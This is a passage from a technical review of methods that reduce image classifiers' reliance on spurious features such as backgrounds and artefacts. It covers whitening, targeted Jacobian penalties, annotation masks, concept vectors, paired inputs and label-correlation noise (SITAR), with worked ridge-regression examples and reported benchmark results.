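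The ℓ2 case corresponds to a uniform Jacobian penalty. Its loss rises with the error and the length of θ, and the squares of both are convex, so its minimiser is also the ridge solution for some λ. Moayeri and colleagues describe ℓ1 and ℓ2 training as producing spurious reliance regardless of scale. The screened example is consistent with this, but the amount of reliance still depends on scale. Reliance on n is 0.04 when b = 0.3, 0.28 when b = 1 and 0.64 when b = 3.

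#### Tests on images

In their image experiments, Moayeri and colleagues used two tests of reliance on backgrounds to compare ordinarily trained networks with twenty adversarially trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks. Other researchers had trained these twenty on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, half with ℓ2 budgets and half with ℓ∞ budgets.

The first test, ImageNet-9, replaces the background of each photograph with one from either the same class or a random class, and the difference in accuracy measures reliance on the background. This difference was larger than with ordinary training in nine of the ten ℓ2 networks but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. For the ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget, random backgrounds removed 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The second test fits a new linear head on Waterbirds and compares accuracy for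 birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds. This gap was larger than with ordinary training in all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The same ResNet-50 scored 56.1% on unaltered ImageNet photographs, down from 75.8%, and a weaker classifier might rely on backgrounds for that reason alone. Moayeri and colleagues partly address this with two further test sets. Accuracy on ImageNet-C, which adds noise and blur to the whole image, fell roughly in proportion to ImageNet accuracy. Accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings, fell by a larger proportion. This pattern is consistent with greater reliance on context, but ObjectNet also changes rotation and viewpoint, so backgrounds may not explain all of it.

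Six further architectures gave broadly similar results, but some ℓ∞ versions of a wider ResNet relied on backgrounds less than the ordinary network, which the linear theory doesn't explain. The theory also assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. None of the image experiments measured background amplitude or trained with a Jacobian penalty. The experiments are good evidence that training for small-perturbation robustness can increase reliance on backgrounds, but weaker evidence that amplitude is the reason.

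Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green so that the tint predicted the class group, trained ordinary networks on them, and attacked the networks on test images with the same correlation. A stronger correlation improved accuracy under attack by up to four times as much as it improved accuracy without an attack. The tint adds 0.25 to one colour channel at all 1,024 pixels, which moves the image by a Euclidean distance of up to 8. A small perturbation cannot undo that, so a network that relies on the tint is robust to attack but would fail badly if the two class groups swapped tints.

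### Amplitude inside a learned representation

The same bias affects the head. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, a September preprint, study linear probes, which are linear heads fitted on the fixed representation of a trained network. They rewrite the usual penalty on squared weights in coordinates where every principal direction of the representation has variance one. If v_j is the weight on direction j in those coordinates, and a_j is the standard deviation of the representation along it, the penalty is proportional to

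v₁²/a₁² + v₂²/a₂² + v₃²/a₃² + …

If one direction has three times the amplitude of another, relying on it adds a ninth as much to the penalty. The preference for the larger direction remains without the penalty, because gradient descent on separable data converges to the classifier that separates the classes with the smallest weights. This confirms the linear part of the argument by Moayeri and colleagues in a setting without an attacker.

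Their remedy is to whiten the data, which means centring it and transforming it so that every principal direction has the same variance. Standardising only rescales each coordinate to variance one. It doesn't remove correlations between coordinates, so the principal directions still have unequal variances, as in the screened example with b = 1.

In a simulation of whitening, the spurious feature agrees with the label for 90% of 1,000 training points and has five times the scale of the core feature. The remaining coordinates are noise. Ordinary logistic regression uses the spurious feature for most points and fits the exceptions using the noise coordinates. After whitening, accuracy is nearly perfect even in the worst group if there are fewer noise coordinates than training points. A theorem covers the case with more noise coordinates than training points. For the simulation's settings, its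 limits are a weight of 0.97 on the core feature and the equivalent of 0.02 on the spurious one, regardless of the spurious feature's scale.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of a probe on a fine-tuned ResNet-50 by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardising. Standardising, which rescales each coordinate separately, must therefore have lowered accuracy by about ten points, so it is not a safe substitute for whitening. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA, but it made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words are the spurious feature. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be one of the large, simple features that whitening makes a probe less likely to rely on.

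In the case the theorem covers, the whitened classifier is a least-squares solution. Whitening can therefore cancel the preference for large features, but it doesn't remove any reliance on spurious features that least squares itself would have. In the regression example of Arjovsky and colleagues, whitening alone would leave most of the weight on the spurious variable.

Other researchers equalise the directions while the encoder is learning the representation. *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization* (Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) studies self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels by giving similar representations to altered copies of the same image. It traces failures on spurious features to an early reliance on the dominant singular directions of the feature matrix, and adds a training term that pushes the covariance of the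 features towards equal eigenvalues. It reports consistent gains in robustness and transfer for two self-supervised methods, SimCLR and SimSiam. The added term equalises how much the output features vary, whereas a uniform Jacobian penalty restrains the encoder's response to the input without equalising it.

### Large patterns, rare patterns and noise

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) had already linked the size of a spurious feature to how readily networks learn it. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, they added a fixed pattern to between one and a few thousand training images of a single class. They counted the test images for which adding the pattern noticeably raised the predicted probability of that class. With the most conspicuous pattern, one to three altered images among at least 50,000 were enough for networks to learn the association. Across seven patterns,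 the average distance by which a pattern moved an image correlated with this count at 0.91 on MNIST, 0.84 on Fashion (small images of clothing) and 0.98 on CIFAR-10. There were only seven patterns, and the largest were random noise spread over the whole image, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of spread.

The same study appears to contain a counterexample. Gaussian input noise and weight decay, which are both closely related to a uniform penalty, reduced the networks' response to a pattern that appeared in 1 to 100 training images, with little loss of accuracy when Yang and colleagues chose the strength well. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, by contrast, strong weight decay hurt performance on Waterbirds.

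A possible explanation is that a pattern's amplitude depends on how common it is. If a pattern is present in a fraction p of the images, its amplitude is the distance it moves an image multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of its presence. One of the patterns moved a CIFAR-10 image by 4.34 on average. Its amplitude is only 0.06 when it is in ten of 50,000 training images, but would be 2.17 if it were in half of them. Ridge regression with λ = 1 would keep under 1% of the response in the first case and 82% in the second. A uniform penalty may therefore be a reasonable defence against rare spurious patterns even when it fails against common ones that move an image just as far.

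Nonlinear networks may also respond to noise in ways that ridge regression does not capture. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) analyses single gradient steps in two-layer networks when the data have one direction of unusually large variance. Adding equal noise in all directions weakened the part of the gradient aligned with that direction, relative to the rest. A fully trained ridge predictor instead favours the large direction. The results are compatible because one describes a gradient step and the other a final solution, but they make it unsafe to predict the effect of noise on a deep network from amplitudes alone. The paper also reports that a Jacobian penalty strengthens the large direction, but that penalty acts on derivatives with respect to the weights, not the input, so the finding does not carry over.

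### Measuring and equalising the amplitudes

A developer can estimate both amplitudes before training. The simplest way is to make pairs of inputs that differ in one feature, for example by pasting the same bird onto a pond and a forest, and then different birds onto the same pond. The developer should measure the differences after any pixel normalisation, in the units in which the penalty acts. Averaging the differences over many pairs removes scenery peculiar to single photographs and leaves what consistently separates water from land. The amplitude is the length of this average difference multiplied by √(p(1 − p)).

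In the Waterbirds training set, 26% of images have a water background and 23% show a waterbird. The multipliers are therefore 0.44 and 0.42, which are so close that the comparison depends almost entirely on the two lengths. If the bird filled a quarter of the photograph, and the average difference per pixel were the same for bird and background, the background's amplitude would be about √3, or 1.7, times the bird's.

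If the spurious feature has the smaller amplitude, a uniform penalty in the original units is worth trying, and whitening could do harm. In the direct-influence example with b = 0.3, the penalty cuts the relative reliance on n to 0.08, and whitening first would bring it back to 0.5. If the spurious feature has the larger amplitude, the developer should rescale or whiten before applying the penalty. The screened example, again with λ = 1, shows the difference:

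| Input to the penalised predictor | Reliance on s | Reliance on n | Average slope on s in training | Slope after reversal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original, b = 3 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.79 | −0.36 |
| Standardised, b = 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Spurious coordinate shrunk to b = 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Whitened | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Whitening relies on an estimate of the covariance matrix, and that estimate becomes unreliable when the number of dimensions is close to the number of examples. Holstege and colleagues found that plain whitening performed poorly under this condition in their simulation because it greatly magnified noise directions with almost no variance. They use an estimator that adjusts the eigenvalues to limit this. Photographs with 150,528 values each are poor candidates for whitening when there are only 4,795 training images. The 2,048 features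 of a ResNet-50 are better candidates, but whitening them corrects the head and leaves the encoder unchanged.

For a penalty on the encoder, the drift identity suggests a way to avoid the estimate. Whitening the input turns the penalty into trace(JΣJᵀ), which is the drift under noise with covariance Σ, the covariance of the training data. The difference between two randomly chosen training images has covariance 2Σ, so adding a small random multiple of such differences to the input applies the whitened penalty without computing Σ. This loses some protection because it doesn't penalize directions in which the training images never vary, such as the speckle of a new sensor. The suggestion also rests only on the algebra, since Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on linear heads and not in an encoder's Jacobian penalty.

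In the table, shrinking the spurious coordinate works almost as well as whitening. It also works under direct influence, where whitening does not, but the developer has to know which coordinate is spurious. Shrinking it tenfold, from b = 3 to b = 0.3, is equivalent to leaving the input unchanged and penalising that direction a hundred times as heavily, which is a targeted penalty.

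## Choosing which directions to penalise

A targeted penalty adds

λ × trace(J S Jᵀ)

to the training loss, where the matrix S sets which input directions to penalise and how heavily. If the developer chooses directions u₁, u₂, … of length one and gives them weights c₁, c₂, …, then S = c₁u₁u₁ᵀ + c₂u₂u₂ᵀ + … and the penalty equals

λ(c₁‖Ju₁‖² + c₂‖Ju₂‖² + …).

When S = I, this is the uniform penalty. S has the same role as the noise covariance in the drift identity, so a developer can also apply the penalty by adding small noise with covariance S to the input and penalising how far the representation moves.

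In the direct-influence example with a spurious feature of amplitude 3, a uniform penalty with λ = 1 halves reliance on the core feature but lowers reliance on the spurious feature only from 0.50 to 0.45. A penalty of 100 on the spurious coordinate alone lowers reliance on the spurious feature to 0.5 × 9/(9 + 100), or about 0.04, and leaves reliance on the core feature at 1.00.

That calculation assumes that the developer knows the spurious coordinate. Real methods get S from five main sources, which need different kinds of information:

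| Source of S | Directions that S contains | What the developer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Known transformation | The direction in which the transformation moves each input | A formula or program for the unwanted change |
| Mask | Every marked input value, separately | Marks on irrelevant pixels, for at least some examples |
| Concept vector | One direction in a hidden layer | A yes-or-no artefact label for a sample of examples |
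| Paired inputs | The differences within pairs | Pairs that differ only in the spurious feature |
| Label correlation | Latent coordinates, weighted by their correlation with the label | Training labels, and an assumption about what the correlation means |

The methods with the most published evidence penalise derivatives of the model's output rather than its representation. Because the representation can change without changing the head's output, the results below are direct evidence about choosing S but only indirect evidence about penalties on an encoder.

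### Known transformations

If a program can produce the unwanted change, a developer can find the direction to penalise by differentiation. Let T(x, θ) be the input x after a transformation of size θ, with T(x, 0) = x. The derivative of T with respect to θ at θ = 0 is a vector t(x), called the tangent. Setting S = t(x)t(x)ᵀ gives the penalty λ‖J t(x)‖². Simard and colleagues introduced this method in 1991 as TangentProp, for changes such as small shifts and rotations of handwritten characters. For a shift, a developer can approximate t(x) by moving the image one pixel sideways and subtracting the original.

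The tangent usually differs between images, so S does too. For example, *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) brightens X-rays of hands by replacing each pixel value v, from 0 to 255, with (1 − α)v + 255α. The derivative with respect to α is 255 − v, so black pixels change fastest and white pixels do not change. A fixed vector with the same entry for every pixel would only approximate this direction.

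The method needs no artefact labels or masks, and it suits changes that engineers already understand, such as exposure, orientation or stain intensity. It is much less useful for backgrounds, since no short formula can replace a pond with a forest in an image. A small derivative at α = 0 also doesn't guarantee a small response at α = 0.3, the value that Dreyer and colleagues use.

### Masks over irrelevant pixels

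A person may be unable to write a formula for a background but can still point to it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let an annotator mark the input values that should not affect the prediction. For training example n, the mask entry A_nd is 1 if input value d is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. To the usual cross-entropy loss and weight decay they add

λ Σ_n Σ_d ( A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk )²,

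where p_nk is the predicted probability of class k. In the general form, S is a diagonal matrix with the mask on its diagonal, and J is the single row of derivatives of the summed log-probabilities. A mask of zeros switches the penalty off for that example, while a mask of ones makes it uniform.

The annotator does not need to know how the marked pixels will change. The squared derivative along any unit direction within the marked area is at most the sum of the squared derivatives with respect to the area's pixels. A low penalty therefore limits the encoder's response to every small change confined to that area.

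Summing the log-probabilities over classes is a weakness, although Ross and colleagues found it slightly more stable than using the predicted class alone. With two classes, the derivative of log p + log(1 − p) is (1 − 2p) times the derivative of the log-odds. The penalty squares this derivative, so it is zero at p = 0.5, where the classifier is undecided and a spurious feature can most easily change the outcome, but at p = 0.99 it is 96% of the squared log-odds derivative.

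#### Experiments with masks

Ross and colleagues tested the masks on small networks with two hidden layers. In Decoy MNIST, each digit has a 4-by-4-pixel grey square in a random corner. The square's shade depends on the digit in the training set but is random in the test set. Without a mask, the network's accuracy was 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. With the squares masked, its test accuracy matched the 96% the same network reaches on ordinary MNIST.

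The second dataset combined four measurements of iris flowers with thirty measurements from breast-cancer cases, so that either group predicted the label. Average test accuracy over 350 random splits was 92%, but fell to 81% when the researchers removed the iris measurements from the test set. After training with a mask on the iris measurements, the networks were almost equally accurate with and without them. In both datasets the researchers planted the spurious feature themselves, so the masks were exact and the remaining features were enough to predict the label.

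Masking every example takes a lot of work, so a third experiment measured how many masks are necessary. Either of two rules was enough to classify the experiment's tiny colour images. One rule concerned the four corner pixels, and the other concerned three pixels at the top. Networks trained in the ordinary way always used the corner rule. Masking the corners in about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the dataset, made the networks use the other rule. When every training batch included masked examples, 50 were enough. At intermediate numbers of masks and penalty strengths, the networks used a mixture of the two rules.

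A developer who knows the core feature better than the spurious ones can penalise everything else. On the same toy images, penalising all pixels except the corners reduced the number of training examples needed for 95% accuracy from almost 10,000 to fewer than 100. This choice of S also covers unnoticed spurious features, provided they lie outside the core region.

Ross and colleagues also describe a way to find masks without an annotator. They train a network, mark the inputs where its derivatives are largest, and train a second network with a penalty on those inputs. Further rounds add more marks. On Decoy MNIST, one round restored accuracy to the level of ordinary MNIST, but by the last round some networks had gone back to using the grey squares. The procedure produces several networks that rely on different features, and an expert still has to decide which network uses the right features.

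#### Features that cover the whole image

A mask cannot separate a core feature from a spurious one that occupies the same pixels. Dreyer and colleagues tested masks on two such artefacts, the brightening of hand X-rays and a text message hidden in the last two or three bits of every pixel value in photographs of skin lesions. Both artefacts appeared in some training images of a single class and in every image of the biased test set. The correct mask for either artefact covers the entire image, so the penalty becomes uniform.

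Averaged over three networks, this penalty raised accuracy by 6.0 points on images with the hidden message and by 2.3 points on brightened images. Brightening can change a pixel's value by 76 levels out of 255, while the hidden message changes it by at most 7. The amplitude argument predicts this order, because a uniform penalty reduces reliance most on features that barely change the input. The evidence is weak, because the two artefacts came from different datasets and the ranges of gains on individual networks overlap.

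### Concept vectors in a hidden layer

Brightness is hard to mark in pixel space, but it may correspond to a single direction in a hidden layer. Dreyer and colleagues use this in a method called Right Reason ClArC, or RR-ClArC. They split a trained network at a chosen layer, so that a(x) is the vector of activations there and f is the rest of the network. They then estimate a concept activation vector h, the direction in which the activations move when the artefact is present, and fine-tune the network with the penalty

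λ(∇f(a(x)) · h)².

This is the general form with S = hhᵀ, except that J is now the Jacobian of f with respect to the activations. Every layer up to a(x) stays frozen during training, because h would stop pointing in the artefact's direction if their weights changed. The encoder's representation therefore still changes when the artefact appears, and only the prediction becomes less sensitive to it. If f is a single linear layer with weights w, the penalty is λ(w · h)², which is the same for every input.

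#### Estimating the vector

The only annotation required is a label t for each example in a sample, equal to 1 if the artefact is present and 0 if it is not. The common recipe trains a linear classifier to predict t from the activations and uses its weights as h. Dreyer and colleagues prefer

h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄),

where the bars denote averages. This sum is proportional to the difference between the average activations with and without the artefact. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) calls the classifier's version a filter vector and the other a pattern vector.

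The direction of a classifier's weights can differ greatly from the direction in which the artefact moves the activations. Suppose the first activation equals t plus some noise, where t represents the artefact, and the second equals the same noise. The artefact moves only the first activation, so its true direction is (1, 0), which is also the difference in averages. But the best classifier subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights point along (1, −1). If the penalty used that direction, a network whose output had the gradient (1, 1) would incur no penalty but still respond fully to the artefact.

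Dreyer and colleagues checked their vectors by inserting the artefact into clean images and measuring how the activations changed. In VGG-16, an older image network, the averaged vector had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the mean change, compared with less than 0.6 for vectors from classifiers. Fine-tuning with the averaged vector also gave the highest accuracy on images with the artefact.

#### Random signs for the classes

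When a network has several class scores, penalising the gradient of their sum can miss the artefact. For example, if a step along h raises one score by 2 and lowers another by 2, the sum does not change and the penalty is zero. Dreyer and colleagues therefore multiply each class score by a random sign before adding them. In this example, the squared gradient along h is then 0 or 16 with equal probability, for an average of 8, which is 2² + 2². In general, the cross terms average to zero, so the expected penalty is ‖Jh‖², the targeted penalty for all classes together. The random signs slightly improved the results in their comparison.

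The developer can also penalise the score for a single class. In one experiment, researchers added a timestamp to half of the ImageNet photographs of tench, a type of fish. Digits are useful evidence for other classes, such as digital clocks. Penalising only the tench score preserved accuracy on clocks, scoreboards and similar classes, while correcting all classes at once lowered it.

#### Results on four datasets

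The biased test sets below contain only images with the artefact. The first three artefacts are artificial, but the collars occur naturally in CelebA, where they are rarer on blond people. Each figure is the average of the results that Dreyer and colleagues report for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. One comparison method adds h to the activations during fine-tuning instead of penalising a derivative.

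| Artefact | Biased test: no correction | Mask penalty | h added to activations | RR-ClArC | Clean test: no correction | RR-ClArC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Brightness (hand X-rays) | 46.8 | 49.1 | 60.2 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 75.8 |
| Hidden message (skin lesions) | 51.5 | 57.5 | 62.4 | 67.9 | 80.7 | 77.2 |
| Timestamp (ImageNet) | 49.9 | 55.9 | 64.7 | 65.8 | 69.8 | 69.6 |
| Collar (CelebA) | 66.5 | 80.5 | 71.3 | 81.8 | 95.7 | 93.8 |

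RR-ClArC has the highest average biased accuracy for every artefact, and its advantage over masks is largest for brightness. For collars, which a mask can cover, the difference is 1.3 points, which is smaller than the standard errors. RR-ClArC also adds less training time, about 20% for VGG-16 compared with 73% for masks.

RR-ClArC can reduce accuracy on clean images. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean skin lesion images fell from 84.2% to 78.7%, with standard errors below one percentage point, although Dreyer and colleagues say the method does not significantly hurt clean accuracy. They do expect some loss where the artefact shares its direction with useful features.

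A network with a low derivative along h may still use the artefact. For EfficientNet-B0 on CelebA, the average sensitivity along h fell from 1.47 to 0.00 in the reported units, but a heatmap method that divides responsibility for the prediction among pixels still assigned 21.3% of it to the collar, down from 26.1%. Heatmaps are imperfect evidence, but this result suggests that information about the collar also reaches the output along other directions.

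A related method removes the artefact direction from the activations at test time, without a penalty. It worked well for brightness in VGG-16 but reduced EfficientNet-B0 to 19.7% on clean skin lesions. On a different dataset, *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) traced such failures to overlap between artefact and class directions, so removing the artefact direction can move images across the decision boundary.

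#### Specifying the wanted concepts

*In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) uses concept vectors for the features that a network should rely on. Its loss penalises the angle between the activations and the subspace that these vectors span, so it constrains the activations rather than a derivative. The loss significantly improved accuracy at recognising squares on a toy dataset in which every training square had diagonal stripes and no test square did.

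RR-ClArC freezes the layers below the concept direction, but Corbetta and colleagues let the encoder train and tried recomputing the concept vectors at different intervals. On the toy data, frequent recomputation made training unstable, and computing the vectors once at the start gave the best results. It may therefore be possible to penalise a concept direction while training the layers below it, but this is weak evidence for a Jacobian penalty because the experiments used an alignment loss on toy images.

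### Pairs that differ only in the spurious feature

Someone who can insert an artefact into clean images, as Dreyer and colleagues did to check their vectors, can use the resulting pairs directly. If x and x′ differ only in the spurious feature, and Δ = x′ − x, then S = E[ΔΔᵀ] gives

trace(J S Jᵀ) = E‖JΔ‖² ≈ E‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖².

The right-hand side needs no derivatives or class labels, because the developer can encode both images and penalise the squared distance between their encodings. Since the pairs are inputs and not activations, the directions stay valid while the encoder trains, so none of its layers need freezing.

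The two forms differ when Δ is large. Penalising the distance between φ(x) and φ(x′) covers the entire change from pond to forest, whereas penalising the derivative at x covers only the first small step.

Pairs also retain variation that a single vector loses. Suppose half the pairs differ by (1, 1) and the other half by (1, −1). The average difference is (1, 0), so a penalty on that direction would ignore the second coordinate. But E[ΔΔᵀ] is the identity matrix, so a penalty based on it covers both coordinates. Dreyer and colleagues similarly found that the concept vector matched the average movement in activations much better than the movement of individual images. For example, a black timestamp on a dark background hardly changed the activations.

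The two images in a pair must differ only in the spurious feature. When Corbetta and colleagues made lesion examples for their concept vectors, pasting a lesion into a healthy retinal image also added seams around the patch. They therefore made the comparison image by pasting in healthy tissue from the same location in another image, so that both images had seams. A developer who pastes ponds behind birds could likewise paste a new forest behind the birds in the original forest photographs.

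A sample of 50 pairs gives S at most 50 independent directions, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Fifty directions may be enough for a timestamp, but backgrounds are more varied.

### Correlation with the label

All of these sources require someone to identify the spurious feature. Pal and colleagues try to avoid this with SITAR (Shortcut Invariance via Targeted Anisotropic Regularization). They assume that simple spurious features correlate more strongly with the label than core features do, so they penalise each latent coordinate according to its correlation with the label.

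The first component is a β-VAE, an autoencoder whose encoder outputs a mean μ_j and a standard deviation for each latent coordinate. The latent vector z is sampled from the normal distribution these values define, and the decoder reconstructs the image from z. The loss is the reconstruction error plus β times a term that pulls the latent distribution towards independent standard normal variables. A larger β encourages disentanglement, where each coordinate controls one visible property, such as colour. The same term tends to give the informative coordinates similar variances, which reduces the amplitude problem of a uniform penalty.

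Training then repeats four steps for each batch:

1. Compute a score v_j = |corr(μ_j, y)| for every latent coordinate j, where y is the label. Treat the scores as constants when updating the weights.
2. Add noise to the latent vector in proportion to the scores: z̄_j = z_j + αv_j e_j, where e_j is standard normal noise and α sets the overall size.
3. Train the classifier f to predict the label from z̄.
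4. Add a consistency loss, λ‖f(z) − f(z̄)‖², which penalises changes in the class scores due to the noise.

The classifier's losses also update the encoder. At test time there is no noise, and the classifier receives the means μ_j.

The scores treat the label as a number. This is reasonable for two classes, but with ten unordered classes the correlation would depend on how the classes were numbered.

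#### The penalty that the noise implies

Let J_j be column j of the classifier's Jacobian, which contains the derivatives of the class scores with respect to latent coordinate j. For small α, the noise moves the scores by about α Σ_j v_j e_j J_j. The e_j are independent with variance one, so the cross terms vanish in the average of the squared length:

E‖f(z̄) − f(z)‖² ≈ α² Σ_j v_j² ‖J_j‖².

This is trace(J S Jᵀ) with S = α² diag(v_1², v_2², …). In the ColorMNIST experiment, the colour coordinate had a score of about 0.72, which gives it a penalty weight of 0.52. That is about 52 times the weight of a coordinate with a score of 0.1, which is 0.01.

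Pal and colleagues use λ = 10 and α = 1 on ColorMNIST, so the penalty strengths are 5.2 for colour and 0.1 for the other coordinate. As a rough estimate from the ridge formula, training with squared loss and two independent features of amplitude 1 would keep 1/(1 + 5.2), or 16%, of the reliance on colour and 91% of the reliance on the other feature.

Predicting from noisy latents adds a second penalty, ½α² Σ_j v_j² J_jᵀHJ_j, where H is the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the class scores. With two classes, ½J_jᵀHJ_j is at most a quarter of ‖J_j‖², and it approaches zero as predictions become confident. The consistency loss with λ = 10 is therefore at least forty times as strong as this penalty. This fits a result on ColorMNIST, where setting λ to zero gave the same behaviour as ordinary training even with the noise still present.

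The derivation of the second penalty omits the second-derivative term that Bishop had to justify dropping. Pal and colleagues assume that the average change in the class scores is zero because the average noise is zero. But if the classifier is curved, its average output shifts by an amount of order α², the same order as the penalty itself. Their classifier uses piecewise linear units, so the omission probably matters little in practice, and it does not affect the consistency loss.

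#### Results on ColorMNIST

The experiment uses the version with direct influence, and colour matches the label in 90% of training images. A classifier that uses only shape can reach 75% accuracy whether or not the correlation reverses.

| Method | Training correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 89.7% | 10.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Chroma-VAE | 72.5% | 72.4% |
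| SITAR | 71.8% | 72.5% |

Just Train Twice gives more weight to examples that a first network gets wrong. Chroma-VAE divides the latent coordinates into a core part and a spurious part and classifies from the core part. SITAR's accuracy hardly changes when the correlation between colour and label reverses, which is good evidence that it has stopped using colour. But Chroma-VAE does equally well, so this experiment doesn't show that penalising a direction works better than discarding it.

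In the first of three variations on the ColorMNIST experiment, Pal and colleagues gave every coordinate a score of 1, which makes the noise uniform. Accuracy under the reversed correlation stayed near 10%, as with ordinary training, compared with about 70% for targeted noise. Uniform noise perturbs colour more than targeted noise does (a score of 1 against 0.72), so the higher accuracy of targeted noise must come from perturbing the other coordinates less. In the ridge calculation, a uniform strength of 10 reduces reliance on both features to 9% of its original level, which leaves their ratio and most decisions unchanged.

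The second experiment varied the size of the noise. Very small values of α gave results similar to ordinary training, and larger values raised accuracy under the reversed correlation until it levelled off at around 65–70%.

The third varied β. Accuracy under the reversed correlation fell to about 10% with a small β and rose towards 75% once β was at least about 1. A rotation shows why disentanglement matters so much. Suppose a colour coordinate with correlation 0.72 and a shape coordinate with correlation 0.1 are independent and have equal variance. If the encoder instead stores their sum and difference, scaled to the same variance, the correlations become 0.58 and 0.44. The ratio of the penalties drops from 52 to about 1.7, and neither coordinate contains colour alone.

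#### When the core feature has the higher correlation

ColorMNIST satisfies the main assumption by construction. When two classes are equally common, a feature that agrees with the label in a fraction q of images has a correlation of 2q − 1 with the label. Colour agrees in 90% of images and shape in 75%, so their correlations are 0.8 and 0.5. Also, no single latent coordinate is dedicated to shape. If nine independent coordinates shared shape's correlation equally, each would have a score of 0.17.

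Lowering the colour agreement to 70% would break the assumption, because colour's correlation with the label would fall to 0.4, below shape's 0.5. If a single coordinate captured shape, SITAR would penalise it (0.5/0.4)², or about 1.6, times as heavily as colour. The most accurate predictor on this training data already follows shape when shape and colour disagree, so the penalty would push the classifier towards colour, the spurious feature.

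The assumption also fails for an ideal encoder whenever the core feature fully determines the label, because that feature has a correlation of 1 with the label and no spurious feature can have a higher one. The correlation between the spurious feature and the label, calculated from the group sizes in the full training sets, is 0.87 in Waterbirds and 0.31 in CelebA. In CelebA, a latent coordinate that captured hair colour perfectly would therefore get about 11 times the penalty of one that captured gender perfectly.

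The method can still work if the encoder represents the core feature badly, or spreads it over many coordinates, but stores the spurious feature in one. Large, simple features are probably the ones that a small autoencoder stores most cleanly. The score then reflects how easily the autoencoder encodes a feature as much as how the feature relates to the label. A developer can check what each latent coordinate encodes by varying one at a time and looking at the decoded images, as Pal and colleagues did. Varying the highest-scoring coordinate changed colour in ColorMNIST and mainly apparent gender in CelebA. If varying that coordinate changes the core feature instead, the developer should not use the scores as penalty weights.

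#### Results on photographs

For CelebA and Waterbirds, Pal and colleagues removed the minority groups from the training and validation data. For example, every training landbird was on land and every training waterbird was on water. The spurious and core features then both have a correlation of exactly 1 with the label, so the training labels provide no way to distinguish them. They trained on 64 by 64 pixel images and tested on all four groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three seeds.

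| Task | Spurious feature | Ordinary training | Chroma-VAE | SITAR |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebA, blond hair | Gender | 27.5% | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| CelebA, attractiveness | Smiling | 15.3% | 53.1% | 61.0% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 23.9% | 11.2% | 31.0% |

The improvement over ordinary training is large on both CelebA tasks, but Chroma-VAE achieves most of this improvement without a Jacobian penalty and has slightly higher average accuracy. Comparing targeted with uniform noise on these tasks would show how much the choice of directions contributes, but Pal and colleagues made that comparison only on ColorMNIST.

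On Waterbirds, SITAR has the best worst-group accuracy in the table, but random guessing would reach 50%. Its average accuracy is 57.1%, whereas always answering "landbird" would score 78% on the same test set. The penalty was also very weak. With α = 0.01 and λ = 10, the factor λα² is 0.001, one ten-thousandth of its value on ColorMNIST, so the penalty alone probably does not explain the seven-point gain over ordinary training.

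Pal and colleagues chose their models by class-balanced accuracy on the validation data, which requires no background labels. But those data contain no minority groups, so a classifier that used only the background could still score perfectly. Pal and colleagues describe the reliance on a β-VAE as a limitation and propose extending the method to standard pretrained encoders.

#### Results on tissue slides

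On Camelyon17, SITAR reached 83.3% on slides from unseen hospitals (standard deviation 2.1 points), and ordinary training reached 81.6% (standard deviation 0.6 points). Pal and colleagues call this a significant advantage, but the difference is smaller than SITAR's standard deviation. On slides from the training hospitals, the two were almost equal, at 95.4% and 95.6%.

They attribute the gain to scores that identified differences in staining and scanners, but they do not show which latent coordinates scored highest on this dataset. A stain that varies between hospitals without predicting the label would have a score near zero, so SITAR would barely penalise the classifier's sensitivity to it. Label correlation is therefore a poor source of S for label-preserving changes. The tangent of a staining formula or pairs of restained slides would give the direction of a stain change whether or not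 the stain correlates with the label.

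## Judging what a wrong or incomplete set of directions costs

A penalty matrix S built from masks, pairs or concept vectors is an estimate. It may omit directions in which inputs will vary, as when 50 pairs have to represent every possible background. The model then stays as sensitive to those directions as the task made it. S may also include directions that partly align with the core feature, so that the penalty removes part of what the model should use. This can be worse than an omission, because the model may end up relying more on the spurious feature than it would with no penalty.

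### Directions that the penalty leaves out

In *The Matching Principle*, Rajput works out the cost of an omission for a linear model. Let v be the weights that the task alone would produce and w the weights after training with the penalty. The loss is

½‖w − v‖² + λwᵀSw,

so the task pulls w towards v, and the penalty pulls it towards zero along the directions in S. Setting the derivative to zero gives

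w = (I + 2λS)⁻¹v.

This formula divides the original weight along a direction by 1 + 2λμ, where μ is how strongly S penalises that direction. If μ is zero, the weight along that direction stays the same, however large λ becomes.

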